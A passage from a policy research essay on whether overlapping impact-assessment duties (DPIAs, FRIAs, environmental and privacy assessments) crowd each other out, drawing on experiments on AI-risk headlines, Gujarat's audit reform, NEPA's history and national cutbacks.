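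Comparing well-funded and poorly funded public bodies is the clearest way to tell divided effort from symbolic compliance. If only the well-funded bodies keep the quality of their DPIAs after December 2027, the cause was a shortage of hours, and regulators can fix it with budgets. If DPIAs become equally formulaic in both groups, extra hours will not help much, and the remedy has to change what reviewers accept.

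The theories in the first two columns differ on copying. The Omnibus amendment lets an office copy from its DPIA into its FRIA, which is a benefit by the hundred-hour arithmetic and a danger by Landau's. Copying could be beneficial for some passages and dangerous for others. To find out, a researcher would need to record where the saved hours went and compare the problems listed in the two assessments. If the FRIA hardly ever lists a problem that the DPIA lacks, the overlap provides little protection against missed problems.

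The theories also lead to opposite advice on who should do the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on job design is that each task should be one person's responsibility. Landau would put two people on the same question and compare their answers, while Sagan would expect each of them to leave it to the other. An office could run a small test by having pairs of officers assess the same tool separately and telling only half the pairs about the second officer. If the officers who know each find fewer problems than those who don't, but together still find more than one officer working alone for the same total hours, then overlap reduces each officer's effort but is still worth having.

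In a simple race to the bottom, the weakest products would go to the most lenient certifiers. Lerner and Tirole predict the reverse when buyers consider who issued the certificate. Records linking products' later failures to the strictness of their certifiers could show which prediction holds, but only for products whose buyers had a reason to care who certified them.

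## Experiments on public attention and on auditors

An experiment could settle some of these disagreements by giving comparable teams one assessment or two and grading the results, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have run related experiments on whether warnings about one kind of AI harm make people care less about another, and on whether auditors report differently when the audited firm no longer chooses them.

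### Headlines about extinction

Critics often apply the divided-attention claim to the public, saying that warnings about existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

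Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with its opening text, on a single theme: AI as a catastrophic threat, AI's present harms, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The present-harm headlines covered topics such as discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich's press statement *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

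Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed likelihood with significance, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they answered all three questions. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines.

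| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | | +0.25 on 1–5; +0.31 on 1–10 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on 1–5 | | +0.12 on 1–5; +0.14 on 1–10 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 on 1–10 | +0.07 on 1–10 |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 on 1–10 | +0.11 on 1–10 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. If they also distracted people from immediate harm, the lower three rows would show negative numbers, but only one number there is negative (−0.42). Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they adjusted their p-values. After adjustment, the −0.42 narrowly misses the 5% threshold (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only change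 in concern about immediate harm that clearly survives adjustment is the +0.18 in the first experiment, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause.

A small experiment can find "no significant effect" even when there is a real one. Based on the published p-value, the effect on impact in the third experiment could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A drop as large as the one in the second experiment therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. In every group, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so the headlines would have had to weaken a concern that was already strong.

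A harder problem is that the ratings did not force participants to choose between concerns, since they could give both bias and extinction an 8. The two concerns do compete for space on a newspaper's front page and for a privacy officer's working hours. The experiment also added headlines without taking any away. If a story about extinction replaces one about biased benefit decisions, readers lose the second story, and comparing them with a control group that reads nothing cannot reveal that loss. Participants also saw only one set of headlines, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage.

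*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that discusses the experiments, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the result more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Any crowding out between assessments would happen at this institutional level. Even if the employment service's director worries equally about extinction and unfair rankings, the office has to decide who writes the DPIA and how many days they can spend on it.

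### Attention and money after 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines each step that the distraction argument depends on. One version of the argument holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. According to the analysis, the talk may not have caused the investment, because ChatGPT's success could more simply explain both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did cause the investment, more investment need not mean less effort on present harms.

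An informal check from late 2023 looked for crowding out in public data. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, used five indicators: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. The check started from the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on extinction risk brought the subject into the news.

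On money, the Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it granted the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Policy gave a more mixed picture. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned existential risk, and the author counted this as some evidence of crowding out. (The organisers had said that existing national and international processes were a better place for present harms.)

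A statistical model of the search data was meant to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Of 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk on searches was clearly positive for two, clearly negative for two and indistinguishable from zero for the other ten. For each standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk, search interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and search interest in copyright fell by 0.3, although people search for copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI.

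As the author conceded, this evidence is weak. Grants for work on present harms rose after the warnings, but they might have risen faster without them, and the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier raised interest in nearly everything to do with AI. The model also assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search. At most, the indicators make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms implausible.

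Newer measurements of attention address slightly different questions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage of AI risks with the academic papers in the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of such risks. Misuse by malicious actors ranked second in the news and third in the papers, 71% of which mention it. Misinformation ranked only seventh in the papers but was more prominent in the news. Journalists thus leaned towards tangible harms two years after the extinction statement. This doesn't fit the idea that the press was preoccupied with extinction, though comparing news with research cannot show what journalists would have covered without the warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. If they are right, the warnings may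 have attracted too little attention to displace much.

Inside organisations, the law may influence priorities more than news coverage does. *Brainrot* (2026) examines where companies and academics direct their work on the risks of generative AI, and suggests that companies put regulated risks first because breaking the law can bring fines or shut them out of a market. It offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it holds, a new assessment duty would move effort towards whatever the duty names, probably at the expense of harms that no regime covers. An older assessment with its own legal force, such as the DPIA, would have some protection if it were enforced.

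### Who picks the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because official inspections seemed to be failing. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The scheme had strict formal safeguards: an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review because it did not believe them. Plant owners went to court to end the requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the audits, but they lost.

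Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the scheme for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other half carried on as before. For the treated plants they made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
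- they paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year;
- independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the untreated plants without warning the plants' auditors. This gave a second measurement of the same pollutants at the same plants, taken by a college that, unlike the auditor, had no client to please. The figures below are calculated from the article's regression estimates.

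| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the repeat reading | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors chosen by the plants reported fine particles in the air at 75% to 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but repeat readings put only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors who invented readings apparently preferred ones that were under the limit but not implausibly low.

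In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The difference was therefore not simply a result of honest auditors joining the reformed scheme. The auditors knew how to measure pollution, or at least where to find someone who did, but their reports depended on who had hired them and whether anybody would check.

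Treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at untreated plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few very high readings at untreated plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11.

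On forum shopping, this is strong evidence that assessors behave differently when the firm they assess picks and pays them. It is less clear why plants picked the auditors they did. Untreated plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so lenient auditors were also cheaper. Plants may have wanted a clean report, or only the cheapest document that would satisfy the law.

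The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of removing plants' choice of auditor, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the changes work only together, because under random assignment alone auditors could still skip measurements that the fee did not cover, and with repeat readings alone a reputation for leniency would still win business. The readings that auditors reported for treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. A regulator that only stopped AI providers from choosing their certifiers should probably expect a smaller effect than the one in Gujarat.

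In Lerner and Tirole's model, a sceptical audience keeps certifiers honest. The regulator in Gujarat distrusted the audits, but plants still gained from filing them because a plant that filed nothing risked closure. A legal duty to file sustains demand for worthless reports, and AI assessments are also subject to such a duty.

The experiment doesn't show whether the audits crowded anything out. The court added them on top of inspections, and the regulator still inspected nearly four in five of these plants in the year before the experiment. But without figures from before 1996, we can't tell whether inspections got worse once the audits began.

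### One team, several assessments

The Gujarat researchers collected data that could help test whether more activity under one regime weakens another. Alongside the audit reform, they ran a second experiment on inspections, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. They suspect this was because the extra visits were poorly targeted. Because they randomised the extra inspections separately within the treated and untreated audit groups, some plants had both changes, some had one and some had neither. The 2013 article leaves the plants with extra inspections out of its pollution results, to keep those results easy to interpret. The test would compare the accuracy of audits at plants with and without extra inspections. It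 would not test divided effort within a team, because the inspectors worked for the regulator and the auditors did not.

Public bodies answer to many overseers at once and often have to put one demand ahead of another. *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2022), a public administration study, examines how people set those priorities. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between described options whose features the researchers vary at random. This design can show which overseer would come first, but not how much worse the work for the other overseer becomes, because participants don't do the work.

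The missing experiment would have three groups of teams assess the same jobseeker-ranking tool. One group would write a DPIA in 40 hours, another would write a DPIA and a FRIA in the same 40 hours, and the third would write both in 60. Researchers would plant ten known problems in the tool and its documentation, then count how many the teams identified in each document. If the second group identified fewer problems in its DPIAs than the first group did, that would be crowding out. If the third group identified at least as many in its DPIAs as the first, the cause would be a shortage of hours. If the second group identified more problems across its two documents together than the first group did in its DPIA alone, Landau's case for overlap would hold despite the crowding out.

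Cost may explain why nobody has run this experiment. If DPIA scores out of ten vary between teams with a standard deviation of 1.5, the usual rule of thumb calls for about 144 teams in each group to detect a difference of half a point, or some 20,000 hours of assessment work in all. Detecting a full point would take only 36 teams per group. Using students or shorter exercises would reduce the expense further but make the experiment less realistic. Even the full version would not detect symbolic compliance, because teams in an experiment have no regulator whose habits they can learn.

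## Fifty years of environmental impact assessment

Governments have been adding new kinds of assessment to environmental assessment since 1970, long enough for any damage to show. NEPA began with one broad duty. Dozens of specialised assessments followed, and from about 2008 several governments cut back the older ones. Some environmental assessors believe the spread of new assessments provoked these cuts.

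### One duty and 46 names

Section 102(2) of NEPA requires every federal agency to plan with a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach" that integrates the natural and social sciences. Agencies must also write a detailed statement for proposed legislation and other major actions, covering the likely effects, the unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the balance between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. An agency could have included health, jobs, heritage and national policy in that one document.

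Specialists created separate assessments instead. Morrison-Saunders, Pope and colleagues (2014), in *Strengthening impact assessment*, list 46 named types found in the literature or at recent conferences, including gender, tourism, language, metabolic and human rights impact assessment. Three of the 46 are attempts to combine the others ("integrated assessment", "integrated environmental assessment" and "integrated impact assessment"), and three more deal with cumulative effects.

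Most of the 46 are names for a method or a specialism, and few are backed everywhere by a law and a body that receives the assessment. A company that builds a road may have to produce an EIA and perhaps a study of protected habitats, but probably no one will require a metabolic impact assessment from it. The figure of 46 is therefore a poor guide to how many assessments compete for any one office's time.

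The types also began for different reasons. *Advancing the theory and practice of impact assessment* (Pope, Bond and colleagues, 2013) traces these reasons for six of them. Although NEPA covers legislation, most countries used EIA only for individual projects, so strategic environmental assessment developed to cover plans and programmes. By 2012 more than 60 countries used it, up from fewer than 20 in 2001, partly because an EU directive required it. Social and health impact assessment have roots outside environmental law. Mining companies often carry out social assessments voluntarily, to keep the goodwill of people living near their sites. The European Commission's policy assessment came partly from a drive to reduce bureaucracy, and environmental aims may hardly feature in it.

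Vanity probably played some part too. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues quote Sheate's earlier observation that inventing a tool is more attractive than adapting one because the inventor can name it and claim some credit.

Separate assessments may also have developed because the original EIA neglected some of its own subject matter. In 1993, two British researchers called social and economic effects the "poor relations" of UK environmental statements, and a follow-up in 2002 found little improvement. Others made similar complaints about heritage, health and ecology. A public health specialist who keeps finding only two pages on health in these reports has good reason to want a separate assessment. In that case, health was crowded out within the single broad assessment, and the new type was a response. If a researcher now found that places with separate health assessments had thin health chapters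 in their EIAs, they would need to check the dates to tell whether the thin chapters came first.

### The 2014 argument

Morrison-Saunders and colleagues start with specialists, who they say work in silos because each type of impact assessment has its own literature, conference sessions and career rewards. A researcher gains less from working across several types than from publishing in one.

Silos produce separate studies, so a decision-maker receives one report on health, another on heritage and a third on ecology. The reports partly duplicate one another, and nobody has worked out how the effects interact. The public cannot keep up with them. Community groups told researchers in an earlier study that they lacked the time and resources to read and respond to assessment reports, so the reports miss criticism from some of the people best able to give it. Officials who have to read the same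 number of reports fall back on simple rules.

Finally, governments cut assessment requirements. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues are not surprised that governments want less of a system whose "bewildering and unnecessary complexity" assessors themselves created. But governments cut for speed as developers judge it, rather than for better protection, so useful parts are lost along with duplicated ones. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues propose that assessors integrate and trim their own work first. Better scoping would identify the few issues that matter to a given decision, and the specialists on those issues would work as one team.

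This would be a fourth kind of crowding out, alongside divided attention, forum shopping and paper compliance. Gender, health and ecosystem assessments would make assessment as a whole look excessive, which would lead the legislature to weaken EIA. This could happen even if the new assessments took no time from assessors.

The evidence for this argument is thin, as Morrison-Saunders and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They say their views rest on "personal reflection derived from our professional experiences", with published support where they could find it. Practitioners' testimony is useful on whether reports overlap and readers give up, but much less so on why a cabinet changed a law, since assessors were not usually present when such decisions were made. The recession that began in 2007–2008, which they describe as a threat to assessment, is also an obvious rival explanation for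 the last step of the argument. To support the argument properly, someone would have to show that countries with many assessment types cut assessment more than similar countries with few.

Morrison-Saunders and colleagues also set out objections to their own remedy. One is that a merged assessment may count the economy twice, because the assessors trade a wetland against jobs in their report and the minister then weighs the jobs again. Another is that experts who make such trade-offs take them away from elected politicians. They reply that experts may improve a design before politicians see it, as long as politicians still decide whether it goes ahead. Their answer to most of the other objections is again scoping, in which everyone agrees at the start on what the assessment is for.

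### Eight replies

The journal that published the argument invited responses and printed eight, from 12 writers in nine countries. Most respondents wanted some form of better integration, but several rejected the diagnosis.

In *The impact assessment 'arms race' and visions for the future*, Cashmore and Morgan (2014) defended having separate names for different types of assessment. They argued that calling something a social impact assessment is a political claim that social effects matter enough to be treated separately, and that folding it into an EIA withdraws the claim. Thomas Fischer added that different settings need different assessments. The five people who began the debate replied in *International perspectives on the strengthening of impact assessment through integration and focus* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2014). They accepted that Wales, where the native language is under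 threat, has a use for language impact assessment that other places lack. But they also thought this supported their suspicion that people create new types for reasons of identity and power, not mainly to improve decisions.

Other repliers pointed to the law. Canter and Ross (2014), in *A basic need for integration*, agreed that scoping is essential but wrote that assessors rarely do it well, because current practice seems to be to include everything. They also warned that some statutes cover only physical and biological effects, so an agency may have no power to assess social ones. Luis Sánchez argued that an agency that fears losing in court will follow the wording of each statute separately, even if its assessors would prefer a combined assessment. If they are right, better professional habits cannot remove the separate assessments that legislators created.

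The third reply is the most damaging to the 2014 argument. Fischer, Frank Vanclay, and Greig and Duinker (2014), whose reply is also called *Strengthening impact assessment*, thought the real weakness was that assessors had never shown their work was worth its cost. Greig and Duinker counted poor integration and poor focus as two problems among many, including bad predictions and weak judgements about which effects are significant. Vanclay added that firms may end up supplying compulsory assessments because the law demands them, whether or not anyone finds them useful, whereas businesses have adopted social assessment voluntarily because it helps them. On this account, governments would have cut back even if EIA had been the only type of assessment.

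Cashmore and Morgan also doubted that there was an emergency. They advised assessors to stay calm about the trend towards streamlining and to take some pleasure in how lively the field had become. In the remaining two replies, Davide Geneletti supported integration because it helps decision-makers compare alternatives, and Kim and Wolf asked which contents and formats there were to integrate.

Retief and colleagues reported that every reply agreed on the need to demonstrate effectiveness better, and they turned the causes of proliferation into a question for research. They did not defend their original position point by point. They retreated considerably from their call to arms and left the causal claim about cutbacks untested.

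### Length, duration and screening in the United States

Critics of NEPA usually start with the length of the documents. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, had advised since the 1970s that the text of a final environmental impact statement should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals. The council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, which had an average length of 661 pages and a median of 447, excluding appendices. The appendices averaged another 1,042 pages.

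| Final statements | 150 pages or fewer | 300 pages or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018, whole document without appendices | 7% | 27% |
| 2018 only, counting just the text | 19% | 51% |

The second row is the fairer test because the limits never applied to summaries, contents pages and lists of preparers. By that measure, four in five statements still exceeded the normal limit. The overall average is raised by four statements for a national emergency communications network, which averaged 5,654 pages each. Without them it would fall to about 630.

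Long documents would be evidence of crowding out only if other assessment regimes had made them long. The Council on Environmental Quality mentions that possibility, along with project complexity, the number of agencies involved, public comments and fear of lawsuits, but it did not measure the effect of any of them. One of its notes complicates the matter further. Some agencies put the documents that several laws require into a single statement, which makes that statement longer while perhaps reducing the total amount of paper. The US fisheries and oceans agency, NOAA, does this routinely. Its 24 final statements had a median length of 393 pages, below the government-wide median, so combining several laws' requirements need not produce a monster. (NOAA's projects differ from highways and mines, so the comparison is rough.)

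The time taken to prepare an environmental impact statement rose and then fell. The free-market Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* reports that the average grew by 39.5 days a year between 2000 and 2018, a total of nearly two years. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time from the first public notice to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The share completed within two years rose from 24% to 41%.

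Statements took less time after 2019, although the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the other laws that run alongside NEPA were still in force. That fall would be hard to explain if the additional regimes were what made statements slow. Better management or more staff would explain it more easily. However, the figures cover only finished statements, so a project that has been stuck since 2015 does not appear until somebody completes it. They also count calendar time, including months when an applicant ran out of money and nobody did any work.

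About 99% of environmental analyses under NEPA take one of two forms shorter than a full statement. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that an agency has already found to be harmless, and an environmental assessment is a brief study of whether a full statement is needed. At the Department of Transportation, environmental assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. It cites a 2011 finding by the Congressional Research Service that few data existed to show otherwise.

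Screening on this scale can mean two different things. An agency may reroute a road around a marsh so that the project's effects are no longer "significant", which protects the marsh and spares the agency a full statement. Or it may describe a damaging project as minor. The count of statements is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to visit the sites to tell them apart.

### Whether the assessments changed decisions

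The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so the law does not require a federal agency to choose the least harmful option. An agency that writes an excellent impact statement and then builds a harmful dam has complied, so compliance records don't show whether the statements influence decisions.

Bond, Pope and colleagues (2013), in *Impact assessment*, cite an Australian study in which developers believed that assessment had led to significant environmental improvements in only 11% of cases. The assessments had cost between A$130,000 and A$2.23 million each. If the developers were right, eight or nine assessments in ten were compliance on paper only, or close to it.

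The 11% figure may be too low. Developers paid for the assessments and had little motive to praise them. More importantly, an assessment may have most of its effect before it begins. A company that expects scrutiny may never propose the worst site, and nobody records the proposals that companies drop. Bond and colleagues see signs of this in Western Australia, where large mining companies now have substantial environmental departments, and where Rio Tinto and BHP Billiton voluntarily submitted long-term expansion plans for assessment. It is hard to tell how much of this behavior is due to assessment, since the companies also had to consider their shareholders and public reputation.

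For crowding out, the level of EIA's influence matters less than whether it rose or fell over time. If proliferation had weakened EIA, its quality should have declined as the other types spread. Bond and colleagues, the same five people as in the 2014 debate, reviewed only five years of government cutbacks, but they wrote that a similar review over 20 years would probably show a "very beneficial trajectory". Strategic, health and social assessment became established during roughly those 20 years, which began in the early 1990s. Bond and colleagues did not measure this improvement, and EIA might have improved even faster without the other types. Still, they believe that proliferation is harmful and also think that practice improved while it happened, so the harm cannot have been very large.

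### Canada in 2012

Under its 1995 law, Canada carried out federal assessments of about 6,000 projects a year. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act of 2012 reduced this to about 20, according to Bond and colleagues. The old law required some form of assessment for nearly every project that involved the federal government, while the new one applied only to projects on a list, and officials could exempt many of those. Most of the 6,000 assessments were brief screenings of small projects, so the drop is less extreme than it looks.

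The new Act also changed the remaining assessments. It limited even the most controversial projects to two years of assessment, restricted who could take part, and narrowed the subject matter largely to fish, migratory birds, federal land, Indigenous peoples and cross-border effects. Developers had to finish a design before the screening, so the assessment came too late to influence it much, and that influence may be the main benefit of any assessment.

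The government justified the law by citing delays, especially to energy projects. Bond and colleagues cite a 2013 study by de Kerckhove and others that called excessively long federal reviews "largely a myth" and found that review times had generally met the government's own preferred timelines before the change. If so, delay was more a justification for the law than a cause of it.

Duplication came up too, but of a different kind from the one that worried Morrison-Saunders and colleagues. Ministers promised "one project, one review", meaning that Ottawa and a province should not both assess the same mine. Overlap between two governments' assessment regimes was therefore at least part of the public case, but the spread of gender, health or ecosystem assessments was not a prominent part. Politics fits the later history better than proliferation does. A Conservative government passed the 2012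 law, and in 2019 a Liberal one replaced it with a law that also covers health, social and economic effects. Legislators who thought there were too many kinds of assessment would be unlikely to choose a broader one.

### Britain and the equality assessments

In November 2012 the British prime minister, David Cameron, told a conference of business leaders that he was "calling time" on equality impact assessments, which examined how a proposed policy would affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. He said officials could consider equality while making a policy, without extra box-ticking, and presented the change as part of a drive to act faster in an economic emergency.

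Britain had already tried a version of the 2014 remedy. Between 2000 and 2006, Parliament gave public bodies separate duties on race, disability and gender, one at a time. The Equality Act 2010 merged them into a single duty to have "due regard" to equality, in force from April 2011. The prime minister still turned against the assessments 19 months later. One case cannot show that merging never helps, but here a simpler system was not enough to satisfy the government.

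Assessments had proliferated in Whitehall. The standard form for assessing a new policy listed about ten specific tests, including competition, small firms, greenhouse gases, health, human rights and effects on rural areas. An official with a deadline might well have resented each test more because there were so many. But ministers were making cuts in several areas at once. Bond and colleagues note that the Chancellor had described environmental and social goals as a threat to British business in 2011. In December 2012, about two weeks after Cameron's speech, the Chancellor announced a consultation on raising the size at which construction projects need an EIA. In 2008, under a different party, ministers had also dropped an early round of public consultation from the appraisal of local plans to save time. A government that wants faster decisions will find something to cut, however many assessments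 it has.

Cameron withdrew political support for written equality assessments, but the law behind them survived. The Act had never required a written assessment, and a court had held in 2008 that the earlier disability duty required genuine consideration, not a particular document. Many public bodies kept writing assessments because a dated document is useful evidence if they are sued. If the paperwork had been empty, decisions would have stayed the same without it, and if it had helped, policies after 2012 would have included fewer adjustments for the groups affected.

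Britain also offers a chance to test for crowding out by studying what happens when an assessment is dropped. If ten assessments compete for the same official's hours, dropping one should improve the other nine. A researcher could take a few hundred policy assessments from 2010 to 2014 and grade the sections on health or small firms without knowing their dates. If crowding out occurs, those sections should improve more in departments that stopped writing equality assessments than in departments that continued. No difference would suggest that officials spent the spare hours on other work, or that the assessments had never taken many hours.

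### The United States since 2024

The US cutback began in November 2024 with *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, a case about tourist flights over national parks. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court held that the Council on Environmental Quality had no power to issue binding NEPA rules, although agencies had followed its rules for decades. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump directed the Council to propose withdrawing them. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them effective 11 April 2025, and a final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January 2026.

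The administration justified the removal by citing the lack of authority and complaining about delay. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents the removal as one of the administration's most significant acts of deregulation. The Council's chair, Katherine Scarlett, said that NEPA's "regulatory reign of terror" had ended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure* (2026). By then the median time to complete an impact statement had already fallen by 17 months since 2019.

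The removal is more likely to worsen proliferation than to cure it. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the result as a decentralised system in which each agency's own NEPA procedures replace one common set of rules. A pipeline that needs approval from three agencies may now have to satisfy three procedures, although the Council has published a template that could keep them similar. NEPA and the other environmental statutes remain in force, and Orrick, another law firm, warns in *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations* (2026) that challenges under those other laws remain. Abolishing the shared rules while leaving the overlapping statutes in place would have been an odd choice if the government's main concern had been overlap.

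In May 2025, the Supreme Court considered how far a single assessment regime extends in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved the railway had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that courts should defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their statements, and that an agency need not assess separate projects that the one before it might encourage.

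Kavanaugh complained that judges had let a modest procedural duty grow until agencies wrote ever longer statements to protect themselves in court. The Court treated excessive breadth as the problem, whereas Morrison-Saunders and colleagues had argued in 2014 that assessors should return to NEPA's original breadth. The Council took the Court's line in its September 2025 guidance. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that the guidance told agencies they only had to consider the "proposed action at hand". *Next generation impact assessment* (2021) also notes that wider ambitions for assessment have raised concerns about cost and delay. Combining everything in one broad assessment can therefore provoke a backlash too.

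Congress has come closer to treating the number of regimes as the problem. Two senators from each party introduced a bill on 30 September 2026 that would change reviews under NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws together. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to move towards debating it, but it had not become law by 15 November (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Its supporters argue that long reviews hold up power lines, mines and other infrastructure. They include clean energy advocates who consider the changes crucial for replacing fossil fuels, although some environmentalists are sceptical (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). A wind developer who waits for several agencies in turn has a legitimate complaint about the number of regimes, even if none of them has made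 another's assessments worse.

That grievance is closer to the complaint about overlapping laws in the EU's Digital Omnibus than anything in Canada's or Britain's cutbacks. The environmental cases give some reason to doubt such explanations, because legislators who wanted speed cited whichever fault was convenient. A fair test of the Omnibus's stated reasons is whether the EU would still have postponed Article 27 if the technical standards had been ready on time.

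## Privacy assessments in government: comparative cases and court rulings

Congress applied NEPA's method to privacy in section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002. A federal agency must write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys a computer system that handles information about identifiable people. According to the Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002*, it must also write one when it substantially changes an existing system. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA, and the agency publishes it online if practicable.

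In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' spending for the White House, set out what a privacy impact assessment (PIA) must contain. An agency must identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, say how it will reduce the risks and explain its final design. It must also state which choices it made because of the PIA. This last requirement is the most useful for detecting paper compliance, because an agency that changed nothing must either say so or make up a change.

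All agencies owe this duty, so large differences between their PIAs probably have some other cause. In their 2008 law article *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan looked for that cause by comparing two departments that wanted to put the same technology in travel documents.

### Two departments and one technology

The State Department wanted passports to carry a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip, which an electronic reader can query by radio without touching it. The chip would hold the printed details and a digital copy of the photograph. One danger was "skimming", in which a stranger with a reader takes the data from a passport in somebody's pocket. Even learning that the owner is American could help an attacker pick a target.

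State Department staff were discussing skimming by January 2003. Yet the department's PIA, which had seven paragraphs over about a page and a half, did not mention RFID. The department ordered tests for skimming only in February 2005, several months after it finished the PIA. That same month, it published a proposed rule that rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page.

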